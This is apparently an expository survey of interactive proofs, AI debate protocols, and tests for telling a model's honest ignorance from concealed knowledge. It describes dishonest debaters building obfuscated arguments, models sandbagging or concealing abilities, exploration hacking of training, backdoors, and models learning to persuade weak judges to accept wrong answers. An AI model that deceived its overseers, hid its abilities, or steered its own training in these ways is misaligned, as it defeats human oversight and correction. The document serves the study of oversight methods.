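A prover making the false claim might receive 16, which the verifier could have produced as either 4 × 2² or 4². Over all choices of *r*, heads and tails produce each square equally often, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess. A false claim passes each round with probability one half, and 20 rounds with probability 1 in 1,048,576.

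This lets a trainer who has no labels reward the model for each claim it proves, and so for using the factors of *N* to identify non-squares, which the trainer could not do before. For a 617-digit *N*, the verifier needs only a few dozen multiplications to run 20 rounds. The model still needs the factors. Without them, under the quadratic residuosity assumption, an efficient model can only guess the coin tosses, so it fails to prove any claim, true or false.

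The simple version of the proof can leak information. A verifier who breaks the rules could send 54 and learn from the reply whether 54 is a square. Goldwasser and colleagues give a longer version that prevents this.

### What a single prover can prove

Complexity theorists use the name IP for the class of problems that have interactive proofs of this kind. Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that

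IP = PSPACE,

where PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes the question of whether any input of a given length has a certain hash, so even the reversed hash example has an interactive proof in principle.

The theorem assumes a prover that can solve any problem in PSPACE, which can take exponential time by every known method. In the hash example, the standard proof would require the prover to sum a quantity over all 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible inputs. Later protocols need only an efficient prover and an even faster verifier, but they apply to computations the prover could already carry out efficiently.

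Interactive proofs for such general problems also need an exact mathematical description of the computation. Some steps in training an AI model depend on human judgment, such as deciding whether a contract clause is fair. The theory treats this judgment as a *black box*, which answers questions without revealing how it reaches its answers. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that IP = PSPACE is false for computations that consult a black box.

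In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain why a single prover cannot handle every computation that relies on human answers. If the result depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check all of them. But they prove that one prover is enough if the computation is *robust*, meaning that the result stays the same when a small fraction of the answers are wrong.

Suppose the verdict on a long contract depends on 10,000 human judgments and would survive errors in up to 1% of them. The prover lists the judgments it expects people to make. If more than 1% are wrong, checking 500 at random will find an error more than 99% of the time. If fewer are wrong, the errors do not affect the verdict. The verifier also has to check that the verdict follows from the list, but that step is ordinary computation. (The full protocol is more complicated, because later questions may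 depend on earlier answers.)

Real contracts may not be robust, however. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Chen and colleagues also give a protocol that does not need robustness, but it requires the black box to follow a low-degree polynomial. That requirement is more plausible for a suitably encoded database than for human judgment.

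### Adding an opponent

Debate, a training method that Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, uses a second model to look for errors. Two models argue before a human judge, and the winner gains what the loser loses. The models are usually copies of one model that trains by playing against itself. The hope is that a debater will do best by telling the truth, because its opponent can win by exposing any lie.

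*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for any problem that debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. For example, suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the output of a circuit with 1,048,576 gates. Alice writes down the value of every gate. If her final answer is wrong, at least one gate's value does not follow from its inputs, and Bob points to it. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob means, then three more for the gate's value and its two inputs.

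Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that debate with an efficient judge can decide every problem in PSPACE. Unlike the theorem about a single prover, this result still holds when steps of the computation require human judgment. But both this result and the one about how little the judge must read assume debaters with unlimited computing power. In the reversed hash example, a critic could win by revealing an input that shows the string is bad, but a critic with limited computing power would have no practical way to find one.

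### Errors that neither side can find

A dishonest debater can exploit this limit by making an *obfuscated argument*, one that contains an error neither debater can locate. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report encountering such arguments when they tested debate on physics questions with human judges and debaters. They illustrate the problem by asking whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself.

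The honest debater runs a primality test such as Miller–Rabin, which quickly shows that the number is composite. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no factor in the lower half of the range from 2 to its square root and none in the upper half. One of those two claims must be false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. Anyone who could repeatedly choose the half that contains a factor would find one within about 1,024 steps.

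If the honest debater picks a half at random each time the dishonest one divides the range, the debate will almost certainly end in a small range that contains no factor. The dishonest debater can also reply that the proof of the primality test must contain an error somewhere. The judge then sees two long arguments, each with an opponent who insists that it is wrong but cannot show where.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this argument would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than checking a proof. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss. A debater could build one by repeatedly choosing a plausible subclaim that would probably be true if the debater's answer were right and would have about a 50% chance of being true if the answer were wrong. After enough repetitions, the debater would either be defending something true or have made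 enough false assumptions to support almost any conclusion.

Honest arguments did not look very different. One had about 30 steps when it was less than half complete, and the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident in individual steps. Experts also know many things from experience that they cannot quickly break down into steps a layperson could check.

Obfuscation can make honesty harder than deception, because the honest side has to find the error in an argument that the dishonest side only had to construct. If an argument divides each claim into 10 subclaims, repeats this for six levels, and contains a single flaw, a random path through it has a one in a million chance of reaching that flaw. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust only conclusions that could be verified with that same computing power.

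### Doubly-efficient debate

The protocol in the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoids obfuscation by requiring the whole argument to be written out in steps that a person could check. Alice carries out an agreed procedure and records every step. Bob can repeat the procedure to find any step that Alice got wrong, and the judge checks only the step he points to. If the procedure takes *T* steps, an honest debater needs time proportional to *T* log *T*. The judge consults human judgment a fixed number of times, however large *T* is. An honest debater who follows this protocol always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

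The result assumes people always give the same answer to the same question. A second version allows them to disagree. Alice gives a probability for each step, and the debaters make a random choice with that probability, using a method neither can rig. In one example, Alice reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and says that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in one of them. If Bob objects, human raters examine that study, and Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%.

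Many small errors in such probabilities could still add up to a wrong conclusion. The theorem therefore assumes that the procedure is *K*-Lipschitz, which means that if the probability of each human answer changes by at most δ, the probability of the final result changes by at most *K*δ. The number of human judgments grows with *K*². That can be a large number even when it does not grow with *T*. With the constants printed in the protocol, *K* = 1 requires about 20 million samples of human judgment, because the raters have to measure Alice's probability to within a fraction of a percentage point. (A version that the authors checked with the proof assistant Lean uses different constants.)

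Alice doesn't need instructions if she can propose a solution with a complete argument that someone with enough time could verify. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that a model's own calculation may be short while the version that people can judge is too long for the model to write out. The debaters could then explore only part of the long version, which makes obfuscation possible again.

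### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues lets Bob express uncertainty about where an error lies instead of having to find it. Alice is now the prover and Bob is the *estimator*:

1. Alice gives her answer, and Bob gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into *q* subclaims.
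3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, which together imply a new probability for the original claim. If the new figure differs from the old one in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
4. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for it. In the last round, human judgment takes the place of Bob's new estimate.

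Alice also receives an initial reward that depends on how well her answer agrees with Bob's first probability.

Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime and divides the range from 2 to its square root into 10 parts that seem equally likely to contain a factor. Bob knows that exactly one part contains a factor, so he gives each of her subclaims ("this part contains no factor") a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true subclaim, for which Bob's probability is only 10 percentage points too low. If she divides that part into 10 again, he gives each smaller part a 99% chance of containing no factor. If Alice keeps betting that his probabilities are too low, her frequent small gains and rare large loss will cancel out on average. Bob can therefore defeat the argument without knowing the factor.

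The main theorem has two parts. Let *d* be the depth of the debate, that is, how many times the protocol can break a claim down, and let ρ measure how sensitive the argument is to errors in its subclaims. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and the argument is stable enough, honesty earns her an expected payoff of at least

1/ρ^(*d*+1)

on nearly all questions, whatever Bob does. But for any strategy Alice uses, honest or not, some Bob keeps her average payoff to at most

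Pr[Alice's answer is correct]/ρ^(*d*+1) + η,

where η is a small allowance for error. With ρ = 2 and *d* = 3, an honest Alice can earn at least 1/16, while an Alice who is right half the time earns at most about 1/32. A trainer can therefore judge from the average payoff whether training has produced correct answers.

An argument has sensitivity ρ if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. Overturning 10 of the 40 at random always removes the majority, but each favorable study has only a 1 in 4 chance of being overturned, so ρ is 4. In a proof that needs all of its 60 steps, an error in one randomly chosen step always invalidates the conclusion, but each step has only a 1 in 60 chance of being wrong, so ρ is 60.

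Arguments with a high ρ are a poor fit for this protocol, because even a small reward for honesty requires a very large number of debates to detect. If Alice knows the answer but has only an unstable argument for it, the protocol may reject her argument, because it can't distinguish it from an obfuscated one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for evidence that is less precise. (Their first version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the corrected paper appeared in July 2026.)

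The theorem also assumes that Bob can use more computation than Alice. The bound on the size of his strategy contains the factor 2^(3*q*), which is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten, so the protocol is practical only when Alice divides each claim into very few parts. The proof uses an exponential-time method to show that a suitable Bob exists, and AISI thinks this is probably unavoidable. The proof does not establish whether ordinary training would find such a Bob.

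AISI also expects most real arguments to contain at least one unstable step. For instance, a debater may have to interpret a question before collecting evidence, and misinterpreting it would make all the evidence irrelevant. The theorem treats such steps as known to everyone. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues add in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that existing debate methods have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that may share the same error, such as 60 studies that all used one faulty measurement.

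### Judges that cannot solve the problem themselves

Experiments can test whether a critic helps a judge that could rarely find the answer alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used visual puzzles. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5% of them by itself, while the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5%. The judge saw each puzzle with a proposed solution and had to decide whether the solution was correct. Adding a critic raised the judge's score by 14 points, compared with hearing only from the model that proposed the solution. The score is on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions.

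A critic also helped in two of the other four pairings, one on puzzles and one on programming. It made no difference in the remaining two. In those, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's view instead of checking it. In the three pairings where a critic helped, the main effect was that judges accepted fewer wrong solutions, because critics gave them specific errors to check, such as an input that made a program fail.

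Training adds the risk that models will learn to exploit the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems using a weaker judge that could solve about two thirds of them. Without a critic, the model learned to persuade the judge to accept wrong answers, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, its accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. When the researchers weakened the judge further, a rebuttal round made up for the difference.

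The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, critics wrote longer and longer replies and won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, although Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a short limit can stop a critic from explaining a real error.

### When no participant can compute the answer

These methods can help a trainer only if some participant can find the answer or the error. Suppose a trainer asks whether a random number with Jacobi symbol +1 is a square modulo RSA-2048, and no participant knows the factors. A single prover could not pass the verifier's coin-toss test. In doubly-efficient debate, neither debater could write down a square root or the factors, so the judge would have no complete argument to check.

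Prover-estimator debate would at least reveal the problem. Alice can only guess, and a sensible Bob gives her answer a 50% probability of being correct. Over many such questions, her average payoff would be at most about half of what a reliably correct prover can get, so the trainer would know not to trust her answers. But the protocol requires her to choose "square" or "non-square", and both choices have the same expected payoff. AISI warns that when no perfect answer exists, "the debate could output anything". Its candidate definition of honesty is meant to address this. Debaters who had to rely on one of Christiano's opaque predictors would be no better off than Alice.

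Bob might also know the factors and still say 50%. If Alice is guessing, she will agree with Bob's first estimate half the time on average, whether he always gives the true answer or always says 50%. Since she cannot predict whether his 50% is too high or too low, Bob loses nothing by withholding what he knows.

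## Honest ignorance and concealed knowledge

Suppose two models reply "I don't know" whenever someone asks whether a number with Jacobi symbol +1 is a square modulo *N*, where *N* is a product of two large primes. The ignorant model has never had the factors of *N*, while the concealing model has both in its parameters and could use them to work out the answer, but withholds it.

These two models give identical replies, as do the models that always report 50%, so no test of the replies can tell them apart, even if the tester has the factors or unlimited time. A tester has to ask other questions or look inside the models. It also isn't obvious what to look for, because philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what it means for a reasoner with limited computing power to know something.

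### Knowledge as logical consequence

Under the standard formal account of knowledge, an agent knows a statement if it is true in every possible world consistent with the agent's information. Halpern and Pucella (2005), in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, trace this account to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka and describe its best-known defect, the *logical omniscience problem*. Mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so the account implies that every agent knows every theorem.

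By this account, both models know whether *x* is a square modulo *N*, because the digits of the two numbers determine the answer. The ignorant model's "I don't know" would then be false, even though no efficient procedure could extract the answer from that model.

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) discusses a similar puzzle about large primes. The largest known prime at the time was 2^43,112,609 − 1. The phrase "the first prime larger than 2^43,112,609 − 1" picks out exactly one number, which is certainly prime. A simple program would eventually print its digits, but nobody would accept the phrase as a new record.

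Aaronson suggests that the difference is speed. A fast method takes any *k* and prints the digits of 2ᵏ − 1, but no known method provably finds the next prime comparably fast. If someone proved Cramér's conjecture, which limits the gaps between consecutive *n*-digit primes to roughly *n*², a short search would be guaranteed to find the next prime, and the phrase would then describe a known number.

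"The smaller prime factor of RSA-2048" also describes one definite number that trial division would eventually find, but by Aaronson's standard nobody knows it.

### Knowledge as what an agent can compute

In *Algorithmic Knowledge*, Halpern, Moses and Vardi give each agent a procedure as well as information. The procedure takes a statement and the agent's data, and outputs "Yes" if it determines that the agent knows the statement, "No" if it determines that the agent does not, and "?" if it cannot determine either. The agent has *algorithmic knowledge* of the statement when the output is "Yes".

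To know whether a statement is true, an agent must know which procedure to use. A correct procedure always exists, because for any one statement either the procedure that always outputs "Yes" or the one that always outputs "No" is correct, and any agent could run each of them. Halpern and colleagues therefore treat the procedure as part of the agent's own state.

In one example from cryptography, two agents receive the same encrypted message, but only one has the factorization needed to decrypt it. Both have all the information that determines the content, but only the agent with the factorization can compute it. An onlooker may know exactly what information an agent has and still be unsure what algorithm it has, and a trainer facing the two models is in the same position.

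To apply this account, we have to decide which procedure belongs to the model. If it is the procedure that produces the replies, it always outputs "?", and neither model knows anything about squares. Halpern and colleagues point out that such a procedure is sound, because it never gives a wrong answer.

The account is more useful if one procedure computes the answer and another selects the reply. Concealment is then a mismatch between the two, as when the model's inner procedure outputs "Yes" but its reply is "I don't know". But these parts aren't labelled in a neural network, and even in the formal theory an agent's state can be divided in more than one way. Halpern and colleagues note that a cryptographic key can count either as data or as part of the procedure that uses it.

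### Knowledge as what someone else can extract

Cryptographers avoid this division by treating the machine as a unit. *Cryptographic Protocols under Quantum Attacks* (2011) says, "We interpret knowledge via behavior." A machine knows a secret if an efficient procedure, called a *knowledge extractor*, can use the machine to recover the secret.

Bellare and Goldreich (1992), in *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge*, give the example of Alice, who logs in to a computer by proving that she knows a square root of a certain number modulo *N*. With the small modulus 77, her secret could be 10, and the computer would store 23, the remainder of 10². A standard protocol works as follows:

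1. Alice picks a random number, say 2, and sends its square, 4.
2. The computer tosses a coin. On heads, it asks for the random number. On tails, it asks for the random number multiplied by her secret.
3. Alice sends 2 or 20. The computer checks that 2² is 4, or that 20² leaves the same remainder as 4 × 23, which is 15.

An impostor can prepare for heads or for tails but not for both, so it passes half the time. Unlike the computer, the extractor can return Alice's machine to the moment after step 1 and make the other request. It then has both 2 and 20, and dividing 20 by 2 gives the secret. An extractor can therefore get the secret from any machine that reliably answers both requests.

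In Bellare and Goldreich's definition, *p* is the probability that the machine convinces the verifier, and κ, the *knowledge error*, is the probability of passing without the secret. If *p* is greater than κ, the extractor must recover the secret within an expected number of steps of at most

|*x*|ᶜ / (*p* − κ),

where |*x*| is the length of the public input and *c* is a constant. In one round of Alice's protocol κ is 1/2, and repeating the protocol makes it much smaller.

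The concealing model never convinces anyone, so its *p* is zero and the definition requires nothing of the extractor. Bellare and Goldreich intended this, because they wanted to capture the knowledge that a machine demonstrates in the interaction, "not merely the knowledge of the prover". They therefore deny the extractor access to the prover's private data.

Another version of the definition gives the extractor a full description of the machine. *Non-Destructive Zero-Knowledge Proofs on Quantum States* (2021) uses it to express the idea that a prover has the secret "encoded in its source code or memory". For a language model, the extractor would get the parameters.

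The extractor must work for every *N*. Otherwise a program with the factors written into it would count as an extractor, and even the ignorant model would count as knowing them. Aaronson similarly recommends judging what a person knows by which infinite families of questions they can answer in a reasonable time.

| Account of knowledge | Does the ignorant model know? | Does the concealing model know? |
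|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence | yes | yes |
| Algorithmic, judged by the replies | no | no |
| Algorithmic, judged by an inner procedure | no | yes, if it can apply the factors |
| Extractor that can only ask about squares | no | no |
| Extractor with the parameters | no | yes, if a general procedure can find the factors |

Only the accounts that look inside the models separate them, and both depend on being able to find the right part of a network.

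### Evidence of ability and evidence of ignorance

Proving that a model has an ability is much easier than proving that it lacks one. If a model prints a factor of *N*, one division confirms it. Many correct answers about squares are nearly as convincing, since guessing would produce 30 right answers in a row only about once in a billion attempts.

Wrong answers can also reveal knowledge. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) uses a method that clinical psychologists use on people who may be exaggerating a disability. Someone who cannot answer two-choice questions will score near chance. Anyone who scores well below that must be recognizing the right answers and avoiding them. On 100 balanced questions about squares, a model that is guessing has about a 1 in 25,000 chance of getting 30 or fewer right. But a model that hides its knowledge by answering at random will score about 50, just as an ignorant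 model would, so this method can't distinguish them.

A different question can sometimes prove that the model has the trapdoor. A tester can square a random number *s* and ask the model for any square root of the result modulo *N*. Each square has four roots, and the square doesn't show which one the tester started with. Half the time the model will return a root *t* other than *s* or −*s*, and the greatest common divisor of *s* − *t* and *N* is then one of the factors. With 77, the tester might square 10 to get 23 and receive the root 45. The difference, 35, shares the factor 7 with 77. This test would reveal the trapdoor if a model refused to answer questions about squares but supplied square roots, but not if it refused both requests.

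Failed attempts are evidence of ignorance only relative to the methods tried. Suppose a tester initially gives a probability *q* that a model has the factors. Each method has a chance *s* of drawing them out if they are there, and the methods fail independently. After *k* failures, the probability that the model has the factors is

*q*(1 − *s*)ᵏ / [*q*(1 − *s*)ᵏ + 1 − *q*].

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model is concealing an answer it knows, and that each method of eliciting the answer would independently have a 50% chance of succeeding if it is. Ten failures then reduce the probability of concealment to about 0.1%. But if every method relies on the model's cooperation, each may have almost no chance of succeeding on a concealing model, and ten failures would leave the probability near 50%.

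*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reviews methods for addressing *sandbagging*, deliberately performing below one's ability. They include further training, monitoring a model's written reasoning, and using probes for signs of deception in its internal activity. The probes vary from model to model and generalize poorly across kinds of deception, so the value of *s* measured in one setting may not apply in another.

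A positive result from a method that can raise false alarms does not prove that a model has an ability. Halpern and Pucella show that a "Yes" from a reliable but fallible procedure is only evidence for a claim, and that the claim's probability after the "Yes" also depends on how likely it was beforehand. If one model in 1,000 is concealing something, and a detector classifies both concealing and non-concealing models correctly 99% of the time, about ten of every eleven alarms are false. A factor of *N* is better evidence because anyone can check it without trusting the method that produced it.

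The way a question was generated can sometimes show that a person does not know the answer. *Proofs of Ignorance and Applications to 2-Message Witness Hiding* (Deshpande and Kalai, 2018) gives proofs in which the prover generates a hard problem and shows at the same time that she does not know its solution. Similarly, a person who draws a sealed envelope from a shuffled pile in front of witnesses can convince them that she does not know what is inside, though questioning her afterwards could not convince them.

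If a trainer chooses two new primes after a model's training has ended, the model's parameters cannot contain them. If factoring their product is also infeasible, the model is honest when it says it doesn't know the factors. This reasoning doesn't apply to an older number such as RSA-2048, because someone once had its factors.

### Can training bring out a hidden ability?

A tester may have a better chance of uncovering concealed knowledge by training a model than by questioning it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on risks from AI, has hypothesized that existing training methods can nearly always get a model to do a task it is capable of, provided that the model is not wildly superhuman and people can check whether it has done the task. People don't need to be able to do the task themselves. For example, anyone can check a claimed factorization of RSA-2048 by multiplying the factors.

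If a model counts as capable only when training brings out the ability, the hypothesis is true by definition, so it needs a separate definition of what a model can do. One proposal is to call a model capable if about 1,000 good demonstrations would be enough to make it perform the task, even if nobody can write them.

Squares modulo *N* provide an unusually clean test of whether a model is ignorant or concealing what it knows. The trainer makes labels by squaring and negating, and training on them cannot help an ignorant model. It can lower the loss of a model that works out the answers internally but conceals them, because gradient descent only has to connect an existing calculation to the output. If training raises a model from "I don't know" to 90% accuracy on new questions, then under the quadratic residuosity assumption, the model must have had the factors, or something equally useful,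 from the start.

If accuracy stays at 50%, the trainer can't tell whether the model lacks the factors or stores them without applying them to any of the training questions. In the second case, the model doesn't calculate the answers, so gradient descent has no calculation to connect to the output.

The hypothesis does not help when nobody can check the result. A trainer who asks for a safety method that will work on much more capable future systems can only reward proposals that look good today. Training therefore does not reward a model for offering better ideas if they look worse.

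Reinforcement learning can fail even on a task whose answers are easy to check. It strengthens outputs that earn a reward, so the model has to produce a rewarded output first. A trainer could offer a reward for a factor of RSA-2048, but if the model gave the correct digits a probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰, the trainer would never see them. The trainer could get around this by demonstrating the correct output, but only if they already had the factor. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) raises the possibility that a model could deliberately influence its training through what it does or does not try.

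A model may still take a risk by concealing what it knows. It might not know which tasks its trainers can demonstrate, and if it fails at one of those, they can train it directly on correct examples. It might therefore reveal abilities that it could have kept hidden. The trainers' success would then depend partly on the model's uncertainty about what they can demonstrate, which could disappear as the model learned more. Carlsmith was unsure whether the hypothesis is true and proposed it mainly as a subject for research.

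### Detecting a departure without learning the rule

Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient inspection can find some kinds of hidden behavior in a model, as Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) proved in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. They also investigated when detection is possible, using a game about backdoors:

1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function *f* from a known class.
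2. A random draw from the distribution selects the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses another function *f*\* from the class. It gives a different answer from *f* on the trigger but disagrees with *f* on at most a small share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, and must decide which.

The class is *defendable* if some defender almost always wins. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose both functions after seeing it could make the two situations look exactly alike, and the defender could only guess.

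A defender with unlimited time can win by learning. It collects examples of the function's answers on random inputs, uses them to predict the answer on the suspicious input, and compares the prediction with the actual answer. The number of examples it needs depends on the class's *VC dimension* *d*, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. With *m* examples, the prediction is wrong with probability about *d*/*m*, and the chance that the examples include an altered answer is at most *m*ε.

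If *d* is 1,000 and ε is 10⁻⁸, then with 100,000 examples these probabilities are about 1% and 0.1%. The defender can repeat the process with new examples and take a majority vote. In general, the defense works when ε is much smaller than 1/*d*.

Every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable. Christiano and colleagues proved that the reverse does not hold. They also found a natural case in which defense is faster than learning, that of decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions about the input. If all inputs are equally likely, defense takes only as long as running the tree once.

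Researchers do not yet know whether any natural class is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. UK AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography*, a list of research problems, calls this a central theoretical challenge. If every natural defendable class is also learnable, this defense protects overseers only where they could also have learned the model's rule from examples. A natural counterexample would show that overseers can sometimes catch a departure from a rule they could not have learned efficiently.

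The attacker in the game can choose any function in the class, but many real attackers can only add examples to the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) considers backdoor triggers that follow an efficiently learnable rule. Under its assumptions about the defender's data, the defender can reconstruct such a rule with no more examples than the attacker used.

### Does deception require intent?

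In ordinary speech, deceiving someone means trying to make them believe something false. A model that gets a number wrong but reports its best guess is not deceiving anyone, because it has no more accurate answer to give. The same is true of a model that predicts reassuring camera footage but does not represent whether anyone has tampered with the camera.

A model is harder to classify when it has the relevant facts but has never connected them to the question. Suppose a model has memorized the factors of RSA-896 from Weis's page and recites them on request. Someone then writes out the 270 digits of *N*, without naming the number, and asks whether *x* is a square modulo *N*. The model doesn't recognize the number and replies "I don't know".

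Aaronson discusses a small version of this case from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Many people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1,591 but cannot quickly name the prime factors of 1,591, even though both tasks concern the same fact. Aaronson explains that knowing a fast way to multiply does not imply knowing a fast way to factor. Likewise, the model has a procedure for reciting the factors when given the name RSA-896, but no procedure for getting them from the written digits.

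Halpern and Pucella's *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* compares four approaches to logical omniscience. In one of them, awareness, an agent explicitly knows only those consequences of its information that it is aware of. By this standard, the model's reply is honest, although an extractor could still recover the factors from it.

If a tester tells this model that *N* is RSA-896 and it then answers correctly, the tester has proof that the model needed at most that hint to answer. The earlier "I don't know" may still have been honest, because the model might not have recognized *N* without the hint. To show concealment, the tester would need evidence that the model had already recognized *N* when it gave the first reply.

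Intent becomes important when a model has made the connection needed to answer a question but still withholds the answer. Training that wrongly rewarded "I don't know" could produce this habit without giving the model any aim toward its listeners. If deception requires such an aim, the model is not deceiving anyone, but the trainer loses the same information as if it had meant to mislead. Someone who only wants the answer can reasonably define concealment without reference to intent.

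Intent matters more to someone deciding how far to trust a failed test. A little training with correct labels might remove a habit of underperforming, but *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that a model with a reason to underperform might adapt to resist attempts to bring out its abilities. It also says that telling deliberate sandbagging from an ordinary failure of elicitation "would be a significant challenge". Ten failed attempts are therefore stronger evidence of ignorance if the model has no motive to hide the answer than if it might have one.

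The intent to conceal may also belong to someone other than the model. Aaronson's talk *Theory and AI Alignment* describes developers giving a model a secret emergency shutdown command, hidden so well that the model could not find it by examining its own parameters. If asked whether it had such a command, the model could honestly answer that it didn't know, even though its developers had concealed one.

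## What experiments show about models that do not know and models that do not tell

Experiments on concealment work best when the researchers already know the answers to their questions. A model may have an answer stored in its parameters, such as the capital of France, or may be able to work it out, as with a school mathematics problem. Other answers may be out of its reach, such as whether a number with Jacobi symbol +1 is a square modulo RSA-2048. The experiments below cover stored and computable answers far better than answers out of reach.

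### Mathematics mixed with politics

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of methods for getting true answers from a model when nobody can supply reliable labels. *Unsupervised elicitation* uses no labels. One such method makes two versions of a claim, one with "Yes" added and one with "No", and looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity that gives them confident, opposite scores. *Easy-to-hard generalization* learns from simple labeled questions, such as which of two numbers is larger, and applies the result to harder ones.

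One test mixed proposed solutions to grade-school math problems with political opinions, such as a claim about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give correct solutions very high truth scores, incorrect ones very low scores, and opinions scores in between. The model, Llama 3.1 70B, had to judge each claim without writing out any reasoning.

Canavan and colleagues measured the result by *relative confidence*. If *G* stands for the scores on mathematics and *P* for the scores on politics, with averages μ_G and μ_P, relative confidence is

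½Var(*G*) / [½Var(*G*) + ½Var(*P*) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²].

It is close to 100% if the political scores all sit near the middle, and 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution. Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method came out below 60%. If the two averages are equal, this means that the political scores have more than two thirds of the variance of the mathematical ones. Yet some of these methods were good at mathematics, with an AUROC above 0.8. (AUROC is the chance that a random correct solution gets a higher score than a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

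For comparison, the researchers used correct labels to train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. It performed well, but they had to give it a target of 0.5 for every political claim, so someone had to mark in advance which questions had no answer.

The mathematical solutions test what the model can compute. The political opinions have no true answer, so they differ from statements about squares modulo *N*, which are true or false even when the model cannot compute which. A method could pass this test by recognizing political language and still be overconfident about squares.

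Canavan and colleagues also varied the balance of the training data, because the failures safety teams look for are usually rare. In mathematics, with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, two unsupervised probes did at least as well as usual when every training solution was incorrect, but much worse when every one was correct.

Another test used sequences of ten computer commands. In the safe sequences, GPT-4o mini tried to complete an assigned task. In the malicious ones, it downloaded and ran dummy malware while appearing to work on the task. When 99% or 100% of the training data was safe, only easy-to-hard generalization exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 at telling the two apart. This method learns from separate, easy examples, so the imbalance does not affect it, and it reached 0.87 with the 70B model. With the 8B model it reached only 0.67, although 0.75 was possible with balanced training data. Here too,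 the model can in principle work out the answer from its input.

The same study provides some evidence about the human simulator, a reporter that outputs what an evaluator would believe. When the prompt mentioned which answer a professor favored, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy, though the professor was right only half the time. Adding extra punctuation to one of the answers usually lowered accuracy by less than five points. On statements from a fact-checking website, nearly every method tracked a statement's political leaning more closely than its accuracy, even when the prompt asked about accuracy. The methods found the most prominent feature in the model's activity, which was often something other than truth.

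### Separating honesty from accuracy

A benchmark that only checks answers against the facts rewards knowledge as well as honesty. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, instead compare what a model says under pressure with what it says when nothing is at stake. Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.) The test has three steps:

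1. Give the model a prompt that creates a reason to state something false.
2. Ask about the same proposition neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no propositions, also ask two questions about related details.
3. If the neutral answers agree with each other, treat them as the model's belief, and count a lie if the statement under pressure contradicts it.

If the neutral answers conflict, the model has "no belief" and cannot be lying. Another model identifies the position each reply takes. The researchers checked 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic verdicts 86.4% of the time.

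*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six forms of pressure. One is a request to continue a draft that contains falsehoods. In another, the model receives facts privately and is encouraged to tell the user a different story. Because the model has been given the facts, this test doesn't need separate questions about what it believes.

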